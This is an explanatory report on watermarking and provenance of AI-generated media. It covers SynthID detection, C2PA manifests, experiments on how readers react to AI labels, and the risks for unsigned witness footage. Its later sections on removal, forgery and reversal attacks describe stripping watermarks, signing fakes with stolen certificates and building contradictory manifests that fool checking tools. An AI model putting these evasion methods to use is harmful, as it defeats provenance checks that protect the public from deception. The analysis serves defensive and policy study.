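The extra information is called the payload. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partner companies, can put 136 bits into a 512 × 512 pixel picture, which is enough for a 17-character identifier but not for a manifest. Google can use the payload to tell apart the models or customers that share the watermark. The decoder detects the watermark and reads the payload separately, because damage to the picture may spoil some of the bits while the watermark remains detectable.

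### Setting the detection threshold

The decoder produces a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a detection. With the green-list watermark, the false-positive rate can be calculated like the odds of coin tosses. There is no such formula for a neural network's scores, so Gowal and colleagues compare each new picture's score with those of a set of pictures known to be unmarked. If there are 9,999 of these and four score at least as high as the new picture, its p-value is (4 + 1)/10,000, or 0.0005. The new picture would count as marked if the limit were 0.001.

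This is reliable only if the comparison pictures resemble the ones people upload. The developers can update the set when uploads change, and the system can return no answer when the score is unclear.

Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common alterations, such as rotation, compression and added text, to 10,000 photographs. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the most severe alterations. SynthID-O then detected 99.72% of marked pictures under those alterations, while the next best method detected 83.37%. In the hardest cases, which combined several alterations, SynthID-O detected 98.06% of the marks.

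These are Google's own results, and they cover everyday alterations, which are an easier test than deliberate attempts to remove the mark. They also concern the partner version and may not apply to the public detector, which Google opened to everyone in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, notes that the public detector's supporting documents contain no accuracy rates, although Google acknowledges in its list of common questions that the detector may, in very rare cases, detect a mark that isn't there.

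Even rare errors matter at Google's scale. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023 and handles over a million checks a day. If the public detector had the 0.1% error rate used in the study, it would wrongly flag about a thousand of every million unmarked pictures.

### What a detection proves

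A detected watermark is good evidence that a participating company's system made or altered the item. In October 2026, the companies participating in SynthID were Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google said that support for Apple would come soon. Google's sample result reads that the media "was made or edited with Google AI" and includes a warning that someone may have changed the file since.

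For images, the detector reports only whether a mark is present, so it cannot distinguish a wholly generated picture from an edited photograph. For video and audio, it flags the marked segments. Anthropic says its text watermark likewise cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The watermark also does not identify the user or the conversation.

A detector also works only on the marks it was built to find. Anthropic's key cannot identify text from another company's model, even if that company uses a watermark too. Google states this limit on its website: "This is not a general AI detector."

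Watermarking is hardest to ensure with open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and run the software themselves. If a separate program adds the watermark to finished pictures, as SynthID's encoder does, a user can skip that step, leaving no watermark for even the best detector to find.

### Photographs with small AI edits

"Made or edited" covers very different pictures. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of the flooded street and uses a generative tool to remove a lamppost. If the tool adds a watermark, the detector will return the same result as it would for a generated picture of a flood that never happened.

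Legal and technical definitions differ on whether such a picture is synthetic. Fábrega and colleagues count media as AI-generated if they include any direct portion of generated content, so the patch that replaced the lamppost would be enough. One American bill in their collection, A 7106, similarly covers anything that "includes any synthetic media". Another, H 5450, covers only deceptive depictions of people, so it would not apply to the street picture. The US standards agency NIST describes synthetic content as information "significantly altered or generated by algorithms". Under that description, someone has to judge whether removing a lamppost is a significant alteration, and a watermark detector can't help with that.

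A signed declaration works better in this case because it can mark the altered region. But a platform's summary of the declaration can mislead users even if the declaration is correct.

In May 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began to label posts "Made with AI" when their files contained industry-standard signals of AI use. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. Meta acknowledged that minor edits had triggered the label and changed its wording to "AI info" in July. In September it moved the label into a menu for content that AI had only edited, but kept it in plain view on wholly generated content.

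The signals were often accurate, since the photographers had used editing tools with AI features. Meta's mistake was to turn a record of an edit into a statement about how the whole picture was made. "AI info" is less likely to be false, but it also tells the viewer less. Moving the label for edited pictures into a menu also makes serious AI edits harder to notice. Someone could add a weapon to a real photograph of a protester, and the notice would be in the same menu as the one for a retouched sky.

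### Text that people and models write together

When a person and a model write a text together, the watermark is harder to detect as well as harder to interpret. Suppose a student writes 800 tokens of an essay and a model adds the 200-token passage from the earlier example. The model's passage contains 130 green tokens, and the student's part contains about 400 by chance. The model's passage alone would give a z of 4.2, but the whole essay has 530 green tokens out of 1,000 and a z of only 1.9. Unmarked text reaches that score about once in 35 times.

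A detector can look for marked passages within a longer document, but each extra passage it tests adds another chance of a false positive. If a student rewrites the model's passage, the mark weakens. The mark's strength also depends on the length of the text and how freely the model chose its words, so it doesn't measure how much the model contributed to the argument.

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, argue that a binary label is wrong for most creative work. In one example, an artist generates a first sketch and then paints over it by hand. A durable watermark would still attribute the finished work to the model, while a fragile one would be lost, hiding the artist's use of a model. They also discuss *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian author Andrea Colamedici published under the invented name Jianwei Xun. Colamedici combined passages from ChatGPT and Claude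 with his own writing and says it is impossible to separate the contributions.

Germani and Spitale would prefer authors to disclose how they used AI and what they checked. Researchers could state, for example, that a model polished the prose of their scientific paper while they verified every claim. Such disclosure would depend on the authors' honesty, whereas a watermark can provide evidence against an author who denies using a model. Germani and Spitale accept that watermarks are useful for finding bots, spam and other automated output, where no one has reworked the text. They object mainly to visible labels on individual works.

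The mark can be a poor guide to who authored a text. If a novelist writes a book in Italian and Claude translates it, the English text is fully marked, although the plot, the characters and every scene are the novelist's. A book that the novelist writes by hand from a plot Claude invented carries no mark.

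## What a missing mark tells you

A reader who checks the picture of the flooded street may find no credential, watermark or label. How much this should worry the reader depends on how many other images carry marks, and wider use of marks has opposite effects under the two strategies.

A hypothetical collection contains 1,000 images, 300 of them synthetic and 700 genuine. The marks are free of errors, so no genuine image has an AI label and no synthetic image has a certificate. An image picked at random has a 30% chance of being synthetic.

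Suppose AI companies label 80% of the 300 synthetic images. That leaves 60 synthetic images unlabelled, along with all 700 genuine ones, so the probability that an unlabelled image is synthetic is 60/760, or about 8%. If the companies label only 40%, 180 of the 880 unlabelled images are synthetic, and the probability is about 20%.

Suppose instead that nobody labels synthetic images, but camera makers and publishers certify 5% of the genuine ones. The 965 uncertified images include all 300 synthetic ones, so an uncertified image has a 31% chance of being synthetic. Certifying 95% of the genuine images leaves only 35 of them uncertified, which raises the chance to 300/335, or 90%.

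In general, if s is the share of images that are synthetic and c is the coverage, then:

P(synthetic | no label) = s(1 − c) / (s(1 − c) + 1 − s)

P(synthetic | no certificate) = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − c))

| Coverage | Chance that an unlabelled image is synthetic | Chance that an uncertified image is synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 5% | 29% | 31% |
| 40% | 20% | 42% |
| 80% | 8% | 68% |
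| 95% | 2% | 90% |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls a C2PA manifest evidence of provenance "when present and silent when absent". This is nearly true at 5% coverage, where a missing certificate changes the probability that an image is authentic by one percentage point, but it is badly wrong at 95%. The relevant coverage is what remains when the reader sees the image, after screenshots and uploads have stripped many of the credentials.

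### Deceivers avoid labels

These calculations assume that marks go missing at random, but labels do not. Someone who generates an image of a dragon for a birthday card has no reason to avoid a label, while someone who generates an image of a flood to fool people will look for a tool that adds no mark, or try to remove the mark afterwards.

Suppose that 30% of dramatic pictures presented as breaking news are also synthetic, but only 10% of those synthetic pictures still carry a label. An unlabelled picture of this kind then has a 28% chance of being synthetic. A reader who used the average coverage of 80% would underestimate that chance at 8%. Germani and Spitale warn that deceivers could exploit this by presenting a missing watermark as a sign of human authorship.

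Labels can therefore cover most synthetic images and still miss almost all of the ones people most want to catch. To interpret a missing label, a reader needs to know what share of similar synthetic images are labelled. Nobody is likely to know this, because successful deceptions aren't counted.

### What readers think a label means

Few readers will calculate any of this. Their reaction to a missing label probably depends on what they think the label means. If they take "AI-generated" to mean "false", they may assume that unlabelled content is true.

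*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from 2023 in which 7,579 Americans saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, either without a label or with one of several labels. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, while "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Because every image was misleading, the experiments cannot show whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones.

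In the first experiment in Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), nearly 2,000 Americans rated 16 news headlines, half of them true, for accuracy or for how willing they would be to share them. An AI label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label that said "False". The AI label lowered the ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, even when the researchers put it on headlines that people had written.

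A second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, tested why. Participants became more sceptical if they got no explanation of the label, or if they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. They did not become more sceptical if they read that AI had only polished a journalist's text or written a first draft from the journalist's sources. So an unexplained label led people to assume the most extensive use of AI.

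The penalty doesn't appear everywhere. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans and found that authorship labels didn't change how persuasive the messages were. This may be because readers can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it, but have to take a headline or a news photograph on trust when it reports something they didn't see.

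### What readers infer from no label

Research on this question began with fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated false headlines without warnings as more accurate. They also showed with a formal model that this follows from Bayesian updating, the same kind of reasoning as in the image example. A headline without a warning might have passed a check, so the missing warning is weak evidence that the headline is true. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the inference "is actually perfectly rational".

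AI labels are different because they describe how an item was made, not whether it is true. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested whether the effect occurs with AI labels too. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with authentic photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Two groups saw labels on three of the AI images, and a control group saw no labels. Participants judged whether the events shown had really happened.

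The "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by only 0.057 standard deviations, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Half of all the posts had AI images, but only three of the nine unlabelled posts did. A reader who knew these proportions and ignored the pictures would have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled image was authentic from 50% to 67%. The participants, who had to guess the proportions, raised their ratings much less.

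Part of this small effect may be beneficial, to the extent that it makes people readier to believe photographs of real events. The rise was statistically significant for authentic photographs but not for unlabelled AI images, although the study was too small to establish that the effect differed between the two.

Other results are mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments on political news posts with 11,044 respondents. Partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic, and labels reduced belief in posts even when their claims were true. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found a total effect near zero on unlabelled synthetic images and traced it to two opposing reactions. Labels on some images made the unlabelled ones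 look more authentic but also made people more suspicious of images in general. Unlike in most of the other studies, the labels didn't change how true people thought the posts were.

In the most detailed test, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge the claims in 24 posts. Each person saw six posts for each of the four combinations of image (human-made or AI-generated) and claim (true or false). One group saw no labels, one saw labels on every AI image, and one saw labels with some errors.

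Labels helped a little with the posts they were meant for. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But participants who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. They were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones than the group without labels, though this difference only just reached statistical significance.

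Labelling every synthetic image would not prevent the mistake about human-made images. A real photograph of an old flood should have no AI label, even if its caption says the flood happened yesterday. Readers who take the missing label as support for the caption are mistaken, because the label only covers how the image was made.

Readers also judge coverage poorly. In the group whose AI images all carried labels, 67% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images. The wording of the question may have encouraged this answer, but the result shows how hard it would be for people to make the adjustment that the formulas require.

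Together, the experiments support a small implied authenticity effect for images, much smaller than the direct effect of a label. All of them were surveys in which participants looked at a few posts and answered questions about each. Someone who scrolls past hundreds of posts a day might ignore the labels or gradually come to rely on them.

### Broken and missing credentials

There is less evidence on how people react to missing certificates. The closest study is *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on damaged certificates. The researchers, who included Adobe and BBC staff, asked 595 Americans and Britons to rate posts in a simulated Twitter feed, then to rate the same posts again with provenance records they could open.

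The records helped expose deceptive images. Trust in composite images fell by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. But about half of the participants saw a feed in which some records were marked "incomplete" or "invalid", and these notices also lowered trust in posts whose claims were accurate, by 0.53 points for an incomplete record and 1.14 for an invalid one. A normal record raised trust in accurate posts by only 0.19 points.

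Each notice always appeared on the same posts, so differences between the posts may explain some of this. Still, Feng and colleagues conclude that people confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture. A newsroom whose software drops one step of a photograph's history could lose more trust than it would have gained from a perfect record.

An uncertified photograph has no coloured warning to draw attention to it, so the harm might be smaller than in this experiment. But the fact-checking research hints that it could still lose trust. According to MIT News, the implied truth effect disappeared when the researchers put "Verified" tags on true stories. Readers no longer gave untagged stories the benefit of the doubt, which is the right response to false stories but also affects true stories that nobody has checked.

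### Witnesses without signing devices

Suppose a bystander films police officers beating a protester, on a phone that can't sign recordings. As long as few genuine videos have certificates, the absence of one means little. But if newsrooms and most new phones sign everything, viewers may start to treat unsigned videos as suspect, and the police could encourage them to do so. This would most affect people who have old or cheap phones, and people who turn signing off because they fear it could identify them.

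This objection to certification grows stronger as coverage increases, from little force at 5% to a great deal at 95%. Young and colleagues, who favour certification, recognise the risk that people will discredit authentic media that lack provenance.

Part of the harm would come from applying the average certification rate to a group with a much lower one. Suppose 95% of all genuine recordings have certificates, but only 20% of genuine bystander videos from this protest do. If 30% of the purported bystander videos are synthetic, an uncertified one has a 35% chance of being synthetic, but someone who assumed the 95% rate would put the chance at 90%. An investigator who knows what phones people in the area use could work out that the rate is lower, but a stranger who sees the video online probably couldn't.

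Supporters of certification can reply that ordinary phones, as well as professional cameras, should be able to sign recordings. This would help everyone who gets such a phone but make things harder for people who still don't have one, because their unsigned recordings look more unusual as coverage rises. In the example at the start, raising coverage from 80% to 95% increases the chance that an uncertified image is synthetic from 68% to 90%.

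Another reply is that platforms could show a credential when there is one and add no warning when there isn't. Young and colleagues recommend research on display choices, along with media education, to protect authentic media without provenance. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, warnings lowered trust in honest posts, which supports leaving them out. But the experiments on labels suggest that some people will also draw conclusions from a missing credential, so careful display can reduce the problem but not remove it.

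Labelling could also help the bystander, because an image with neither mark is less suspicious if most synthetic images carry labels. In the collection of 1,000 images, with 95% of genuine images certified and 80% of synthetic ones labelled, only 95 images would have no mark. Of these, 60 would be synthetic, or 63%, compared with 90% without labelling. This protection again depends on how deceivers behave. If only 10% of the synthetic images carried labels, 89% of the unmarked images would be synthetic.

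The most practical reply is that someone else can vouch for the video. C2PA lets a signer add a manifest to an existing recording, with statements about the recording's origin and history. A newsroom or human rights group could compare the street in the video with maps, check the weather, look for other footage and interview the bystander, then sign the video under its own name. Viewers would have to trust the organisation's checks, but they would know which organisation had made them. This takes time, though, and doesn't help with a video that no organisation picks up.

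### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Witnesses also face disbelief even when there is no certification scheme. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that liars gain from public awareness of fakes. Someone caught on a genuine recording can say that AI generated it, and the claim sounds more plausible as generators improve.

In August 2024 Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for US president, held a rally at Detroit's airport. A member of her campaign staff photographed the large crowd near her plane. Donald Trump, her opponent, wrote on Truth Social that nobody had been there and that she had "A.I.'d" the picture. As proof, he pointed to the plane's shiny surface, which showed no reflection of the crowd. Thousands of people had attended, and news organisations filmed and photographed them from several angles.

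Finding no watermark in the photograph would not have refuted Trump, because Harris's staff could have used a generator that doesn't add one. A signature from the phone that took the picture would have been harder for him to dismiss, because he would have had to claim that someone had tampered with the phone or staged the crowd. But if campaign photographs normally carried signatures and this one didn't, he would have had a better argument than the missing reflection.

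Labels might also make such false accusations more believable by reminding people how common fakes are, but the evidence for this is limited. Altay and Gilardi found that seeing AI labels didn't lower people's trust in news or journalists. However, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that participants in every group, including the one that saw no labels, were more inclined to reject true claims than to accept false ones. They therefore recommend exploring ways to certify authentic content as well as labelling what AI makes. Their example is YouTube, which shows the notice "Captured with a camera" when a video's C2PA data support it.

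The other recordings settled the matter in Detroit, and there were plenty of them because thousands of people with phones attended the rally. But the bystander at the protest may have the only video of the beating.

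## Removal, forgery and contradictory marks

A mark can be missing for innocent reasons, but some people gain by tampering with marks. Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture of a flooded street as a photograph has to remove the generator's label and, if readers have come to expect a camera's certificate, obtain one falsely. The two strategies therefore need opposite kinds of protection. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* explains that a traditional watermark, which vouches for its source, should be difficult to forge, whereas a watermark on AI output should be difficult to remove.

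Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could remove its certificate and add an AI label. Removing the certificate does little harm while few photographs have one, so adding a misleading label is more effective.

### Marks that disappear in ordinary use

A signed manifest can fail without an attacker. Resizing or recompressing a picture breaks the hash match even if nobody can see a difference, and some social media sites delete metadata when a user uploads a file.

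These routine losses can leave a labelled picture with no warning that a machine made it. They also help forgers avoid suspicion, because a checker who finds no manifest can't tell whether a forger or a platform removed it.

Young and colleagues show how one AI-generated picture with Content Credentials appeared on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credential automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the uploader chose to add one, which someone trying to deceive viewers would not do.

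*From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that signed labels can deter removal only if checkers treat missing metadata as suspicious. Genuine content would then need signed metadata too, or checkers would suspect it as well. A labelling scheme that relied on metadata alone would in effect have to become a certification scheme, which would disadvantage witnesses who can't sign.

C2PA's alternative is the soft binding, a watermark or fingerprint used to find the stored manifest for a copy that has become separated from it. Its value depends on how often it still works after ordinary handling and how often it leads to the wrong manifest.

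### The October 2026 benchmark

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested both methods on images, audio and video. They used openly available models and checked whether the licences allowed commercial use. The watermark tests covered 25 configurations for images, seven for audio and seven for video, with 32 routine alterations such as compression, resizing and cropping. They also tested 35 fingerprinting methods, with databases of up to 98,985 images.

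When watermarks and fingerprints were both tried on the same altered images, at least one of them worked on 69% of the copies. The other 31% had no working link to their manifests. Fingerprints identified more audio copies than watermarks did, but fewer video copies. The watermarks with the best balance of quality and robustness were PixelSeal for images and video and AudioSeal for audio.

These results look worse than the 99.72% that Google reported for its own image watermark, but the two tests used different pictures, alterations and definitions of success. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that developers usually choose their own baselines, images and watermark strength, so their figures aren't directly comparable. WavMark's developers report that only 0.48% of the audio watermark's bits were wrong on average after ten kinds of attack, but they tested it mainly on speech. There is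 little independent evidence on video. Video compression can weaken a faint watermark because it stores mostly the differences between frames and discards small differences.

Wrong matches are as serious as missed ones because they attach someone else's history to a picture. The detectors for every version of TrustMark, an openly available image watermark, reported a mark on 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore advise verifiers to check for the specific identifier they expect. This works well for a publisher checking its own pictures, but a reader with an unfamiliar picture may not know which identifier to expect.

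The risk of a false match grows with the size of the fingerprint database. If each comparison has a one-in-ten-million chance of a false match, about one in 100 searches of a 100,000-image database will produce one. A search of ten million images will produce one on average. In a separate test at that error rate per comparison, the best fingerprint method found up to 75.5% of altered images, and the best method with a permissive licence found 65.0%.

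Watermarking can also interfere with fingerprinting. Adding a watermark changed the fingerprints of 62.0% of images so much that they no longer matched the originals under ISCC, an open international standard for fingerprints. A service can avoid this by taking the fingerprint after adding the watermark, but a fingerprint taken earlier may be useless.

### The argument that no watermark can be permanent

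The benchmark measured what watermarks survive in everyday use, not what a determined attacker can do to them. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues asked whether any watermark could withstand such an attacker. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without a significant loss of quality. They proved that a strong watermark is impossible under these premises:

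1. The detector rarely flags unmarked content. For any text chosen without knowledge of the secret key, the chance of a false alarm is at most a small number ε.
2. The attacker can judge whether an altered answer is still a good answer to the prompt.
3. The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often.
4. A feasible number of these changes can lead from the marked answer to practically any other good answer.

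The last three premises imply that the attacker can reach an answer that is still good but almost independent of the starting point. The secret key influenced only the starting point, so the final answer is almost independent of the key too. Under the first premise, the detector rarely flags content written by a person who never had the key, so it will rarely flag this answer either.

Let δ be the largest difference, across all possible tests, between the probability of flagging the attacker's result and the probability of flagging a random good answer chosen without the key. If the detector's false-alarm rate is ε, it flags the attacker's result with probability at most ε + δ. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a δ of 2%, it would catch the attacker at most 3% of the time. A more sensitive detector doesn't help unless it also raises more false alarms. The attacker doesn't need to know the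 key or which watermark the provider uses.

Zhang and colleagues tested the argument on three text watermarks, including the green-list scheme, and removed all three with only a minor loss of quality. They expect the argument's premises to become easier to satisfy as AI models get better at judging and rewriting content.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because it depends on what the attacker counts as a good answer. A huge number of alternatives will satisfy an attacker who wants any convincing picture of a flood. Far fewer will do if the picture must show a particular street, with a recognisable shop and a particular person in the doorway, and the permitted changes may then never lead far enough from the marked picture to remove the mark. Even where the proof applies, the attacker needs time, computing power and a way to judge quality, and the result may be slightly worse.

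Watermarks can already be removed from images and audio with little loss of quality. Young and colleagues cite research that achieved near-perfect removal with minimal damage, and other work in which AI-based image editing broke watermarks designed to survive conventional distortions. Someone who edits a picture with such a tool could therefore remove its watermark unintentionally. California's AI Transparency Act calls for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues consider this an aspiration that current technology can't meet.

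*From Forensics to Ecosystems* requires only "some amount of friction" from a watermark. This discourages casual removal but not a determined propagandist.

Friction is more useful for measuring how much synthetic content is in circulation. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* compares this to testing wastewater for disease. If a music service finds watermarks in 18% of its uploads and knows that 90% of watermarks survive, it can estimate that 20% of the uploads came from generators that add them. If a few people remove the watermark, this estimate barely changes, though each of them can still mislead listeners about a particular song.

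### Certificates in the wrong hands

A forger can pass a signature check without breaking the cryptography. Young and colleagues describe attackers using a stolen certificate, or one whose name resembles a trusted organisation's. A device can also sign a false statement with its own genuine key, as the Nikon Z6III did.

Stealing a signing key may do more damage than removing a watermark, because a stolen key can certify any number of fakes, while each removal affects only one picture. But the issuer can revoke the key's certificate and make all of those fakes fail verification at once, provided that someone notices the theft and the checking tools look for revocations. Nobody can restore a removed watermark to copies already in circulation.

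Anyone can paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture. Forging an invisible watermark is harder, but possible. If an attacker copies one from another picture, the detector reads a real identifier that leads to the wrong manifest. Comparing hashes exposes the mistake, because the stored manifest describes a different file. A detector that reports only "AI watermark found" doesn't provide this protection.

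Public access to a detector increases this risk because attackers can learn from its results. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening a detector to the public. A provider can't simply keep the detector private, because readers need access to it to benefit from the label.

### When the manifest and watermark disagree

A picture can carry both a valid manifest with no mention of AI and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Someone who checks only the manifest will miss the contradiction. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced such pictures to test whether checking tools would detect the contradiction.

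They generated 500 images and made four versions of each:

| Version | Watermark | Manifest | What the two marks show together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | None | None | No evidence of origin |
| Watermarked | AI watermark | None | Synthetic |
| Honest | AI watermark | Names an AI model as the source | Synthetic, and the marks agree |
| Misleading | AI watermark | Lists only an edit in a photo editor | The marks conflict |

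The researchers submitted one of the images to the Content Credentials Verify website. With the honest manifest, the site identified the image as AI-generated. With the misleading one, it presented the image as edited by a person and didn't mention AI. The site could not read the watermark.

Nemecek and colleagues then wrote a simple check that reads both marks and reports a conflict if a valid manifest does not disclose AI but the watermark is present. To test whether the conflict would survive editing, they compressed the watermarked images, cropped them or simulated a screenshot, and then attached the misleading manifest. This added three sets of 500 images, and the check classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

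The perfect score depended on a watermark that was easy to read. The watermark contained 256 bits, and the detector required at least 75% of them to be correct, a threshold an unmarked image would reach by chance less than once in a trillion times. Even in the altered image with the most errors, about 90% of the bits were correct. With both marks intact, the check only had to apply the rules in the table.

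The test included no camera photographs and no images with a valid manifest but no watermark. The researchers' rules label the second kind "Authenticated Content", although such an image could be a generated one whose watermark someone removed. The check therefore catches a forger who leaves the watermark in place, but not one who removes it before signing.

A less reliable watermark detector would also raise false alarms about genuine photographs. If it made as many errors as the TrustMark detectors in the October benchmark, it would find an AI watermark in 59 to 153 of every 1,000 unmarked photographs. The joint check would report a conflict for each of these that had a valid camera manifest, so a newsroom could lose trust because it had signed its photographs properly.

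The researchers signed the manifests with a certificate they had issued to themselves. The Verify site warned that it didn't recognise the issuer, so in C2PA's terms the credential was valid but not trusted. Nemecek and colleagues expect that a certificate from a recognised issuer would remove the warning and leave the contradiction undetected. They didn't test this, but it is likely, because the site never compares the manifest with the watermark. A forger would have to obtain such a certificate or misuse a product that has one.

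### Whether C2PA makes AI disclosure optional

Nemecek and colleagues argue that the misleading manifest complied with C2PA's specification because the specification doesn't require signers to disclose that AI generated a picture. C2PA's documents contradict this when the signer is the program that generated the picture. C2PA's guidance for version 2.2 called for a source type whenever a file has content when it is created, and gave an AI-generated video as an example. C2PA's July 2026 paper on version 2.4 states that the manifest of a newly generated AI picture "shall" contain a source type that indicates AI. That paper is guidance, and the specification takes precedence if they differ.

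The misleading manifest, as printed in the study, also lacks a required action. It lists only "edited", but every manifest has to start with a "created" or "opened" action, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*. Version 2.3 of C2PA's specification calls for checking tools to look for one of the two. The Verify site displayed the image's history anyway.

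The argument is stronger for a program that opens a picture from elsewhere. If the picture has no manifest, C2PA provides an optional field for declaring it AI-generated, but does not require the program to fill in that field or look for a watermark. An editing program can therefore sign an accurate record of its own edits that never mentions AI, and a reader may mistake that record for the history of a photograph.

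Even where disclosure is compulsory, a checker can't tell from the manifest alone whether someone has left it out. Nemecek and colleagues suggest requiring signing programs to look for existing watermarks before they issue a manifest. This would catch many honest mistakes, but the program would need access to the detectors of every company whose watermarks it checks for.

### Microsoft's 60 combinations

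Young and colleagues examined what a checker could safely conclude from different combinations of marks. They assumed a company had generated and signed a picture in a secure data centre, added a watermark and stored a fingerprint. The watermark and the fingerprint could each be used to find a copy of the manifest in the company's database.

The attached manifest can have a matching hash, have a hash that doesn't match, or be missing. For the watermark, the five possible results are:

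- It leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the picture.
- It leads to a stored manifest whose hash doesn't match.
- It is readable, but the manifest is missing from the database.
- The checker can't reach the detection service.
- The detector finds no watermark.

The fingerprint has five similar results. Multiplying 3 × 5 × 5 gives 75 combinations, of which Young and colleagues list 60 as possible.

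Only 20 of the 60 combinations give high confidence, and all 20 have a signed manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. In 16 of them, that manifest is valid and attached to the file. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that does. These counts don't give a success rate, because some combinations are far more common than others. Until C2PA is more widespread, a checker will find no usable mark on most files.

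The watermark is less useful when the picture no longer matches the hash exactly. If a platform deletes the manifest but leaves the picture data unchanged, the watermark can restore a high-confidence result. If the platform also recompresses the picture, the hash no longer matches. The watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the checker can't be certain that nobody has changed anything important.

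In Young and colleagues' analysis, a fingerprint never produces high confidence. Even if it leads to a manifest with a matching hash, they call the result only a "possible match" that a person should review. This seems overcautious, because an exact hash match should be equally strong however the checker found the manifest. Their caution makes more sense when only the fingerprint matches.

The analysis doesn't resolve the conflict that Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated. Under Microsoft's procedure, a checker that finds a valid attached manifest doesn't need to read the watermark, so a misleading manifest from a trusted signer would pass with high confidence. The 60 combinations also omit the case where the attached manifest matches but the watermark leads to a manifest that doesn't, although Young and colleagues acknowledge that their list isn't exhaustive. They assume an honest signer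 in a secure data centre, which makes such a conflict unlikely, but a public checking site also has to check manifests from signers in much less secure places.

### Reversal attacks

A reversal attack makes genuine material look synthetic, or synthetic material look genuine. For example, someone who wants to discredit a still from the bystander's recording of police violence could make a trivial change to it with an AI tool. The tool's manifest and watermark would accurately record the use of AI. A site that read only the watermark might then label the picture "AI-generated or modified", and the police could cite this label against the bystander.

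If the site also showed the edited region and a thumbnail of the original, as Young and colleagues recommend, a viewer could see that AI had altered a patch of sky and not the beating. This would help people who open the full record, but a screenshot of the warning can circulate without the record. Platforms could make the record easier to find by letting users download the complete manifest.

An attacker could also present a synthetic imitation of a genuine picture. A detector would correctly identify the imitation as AI-generated, and the attacker could use that result to cast doubt on the original. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against such claims. They suggest that photographers could one day store their manifests in a shared system, where someone checking the picture could find the original record and its signing date.

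In the opposite attack, an attacker gives a synthetic picture a manifest that presents it as a camera recording. If a checking site knows that the manifest's certificate was stolen, it can refuse to display the manifest or warn about weak security. Up-to-date trust lists and visible security levels reduce the danger, but until someone reports the theft, even a careful site may display the false manifest as genuine.

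Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, or at least keep weaker ones clearly separate, and that forensic investigators get access to the weaker evidence. Withholding weaker results suits certificates better than labels. Showing nothing is often safer than showing a doubtful certificate, which can make a fake look credible, but hiding a doubtful AI label may make a synthetic picture look genuine.

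The airfield image of Nicolás Maduro illustrates this drawback. Fact-checkers found Google's watermark in it, but a watermark without a matching manifest doesn't meet Microsoft's standard for high confidence, so a public site that followed the recommendation strictly would have shown its users no provenance information. A separate notice that the detector had found signs of Google's AI tools would have been more useful, if it also explained that the tools might only have edited the picture.

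Young and colleagues suggest a standard visible label that people would recognise worldwide. Platforms could generate it from a manifest they had checked, and could also test whether a label already on a picture matches the picture's manifest.

### What two layers can repair

Manifests and watermarks work well together when they fail for unrelated reasons. If ordinary handling destroyed 60% of manifests and 20% of watermarks independently, only 12% of pictures would lose both. But a deceiver has a reason to remove both from every fake, which leaves the checker with neither, however often they survive ordinary handling.

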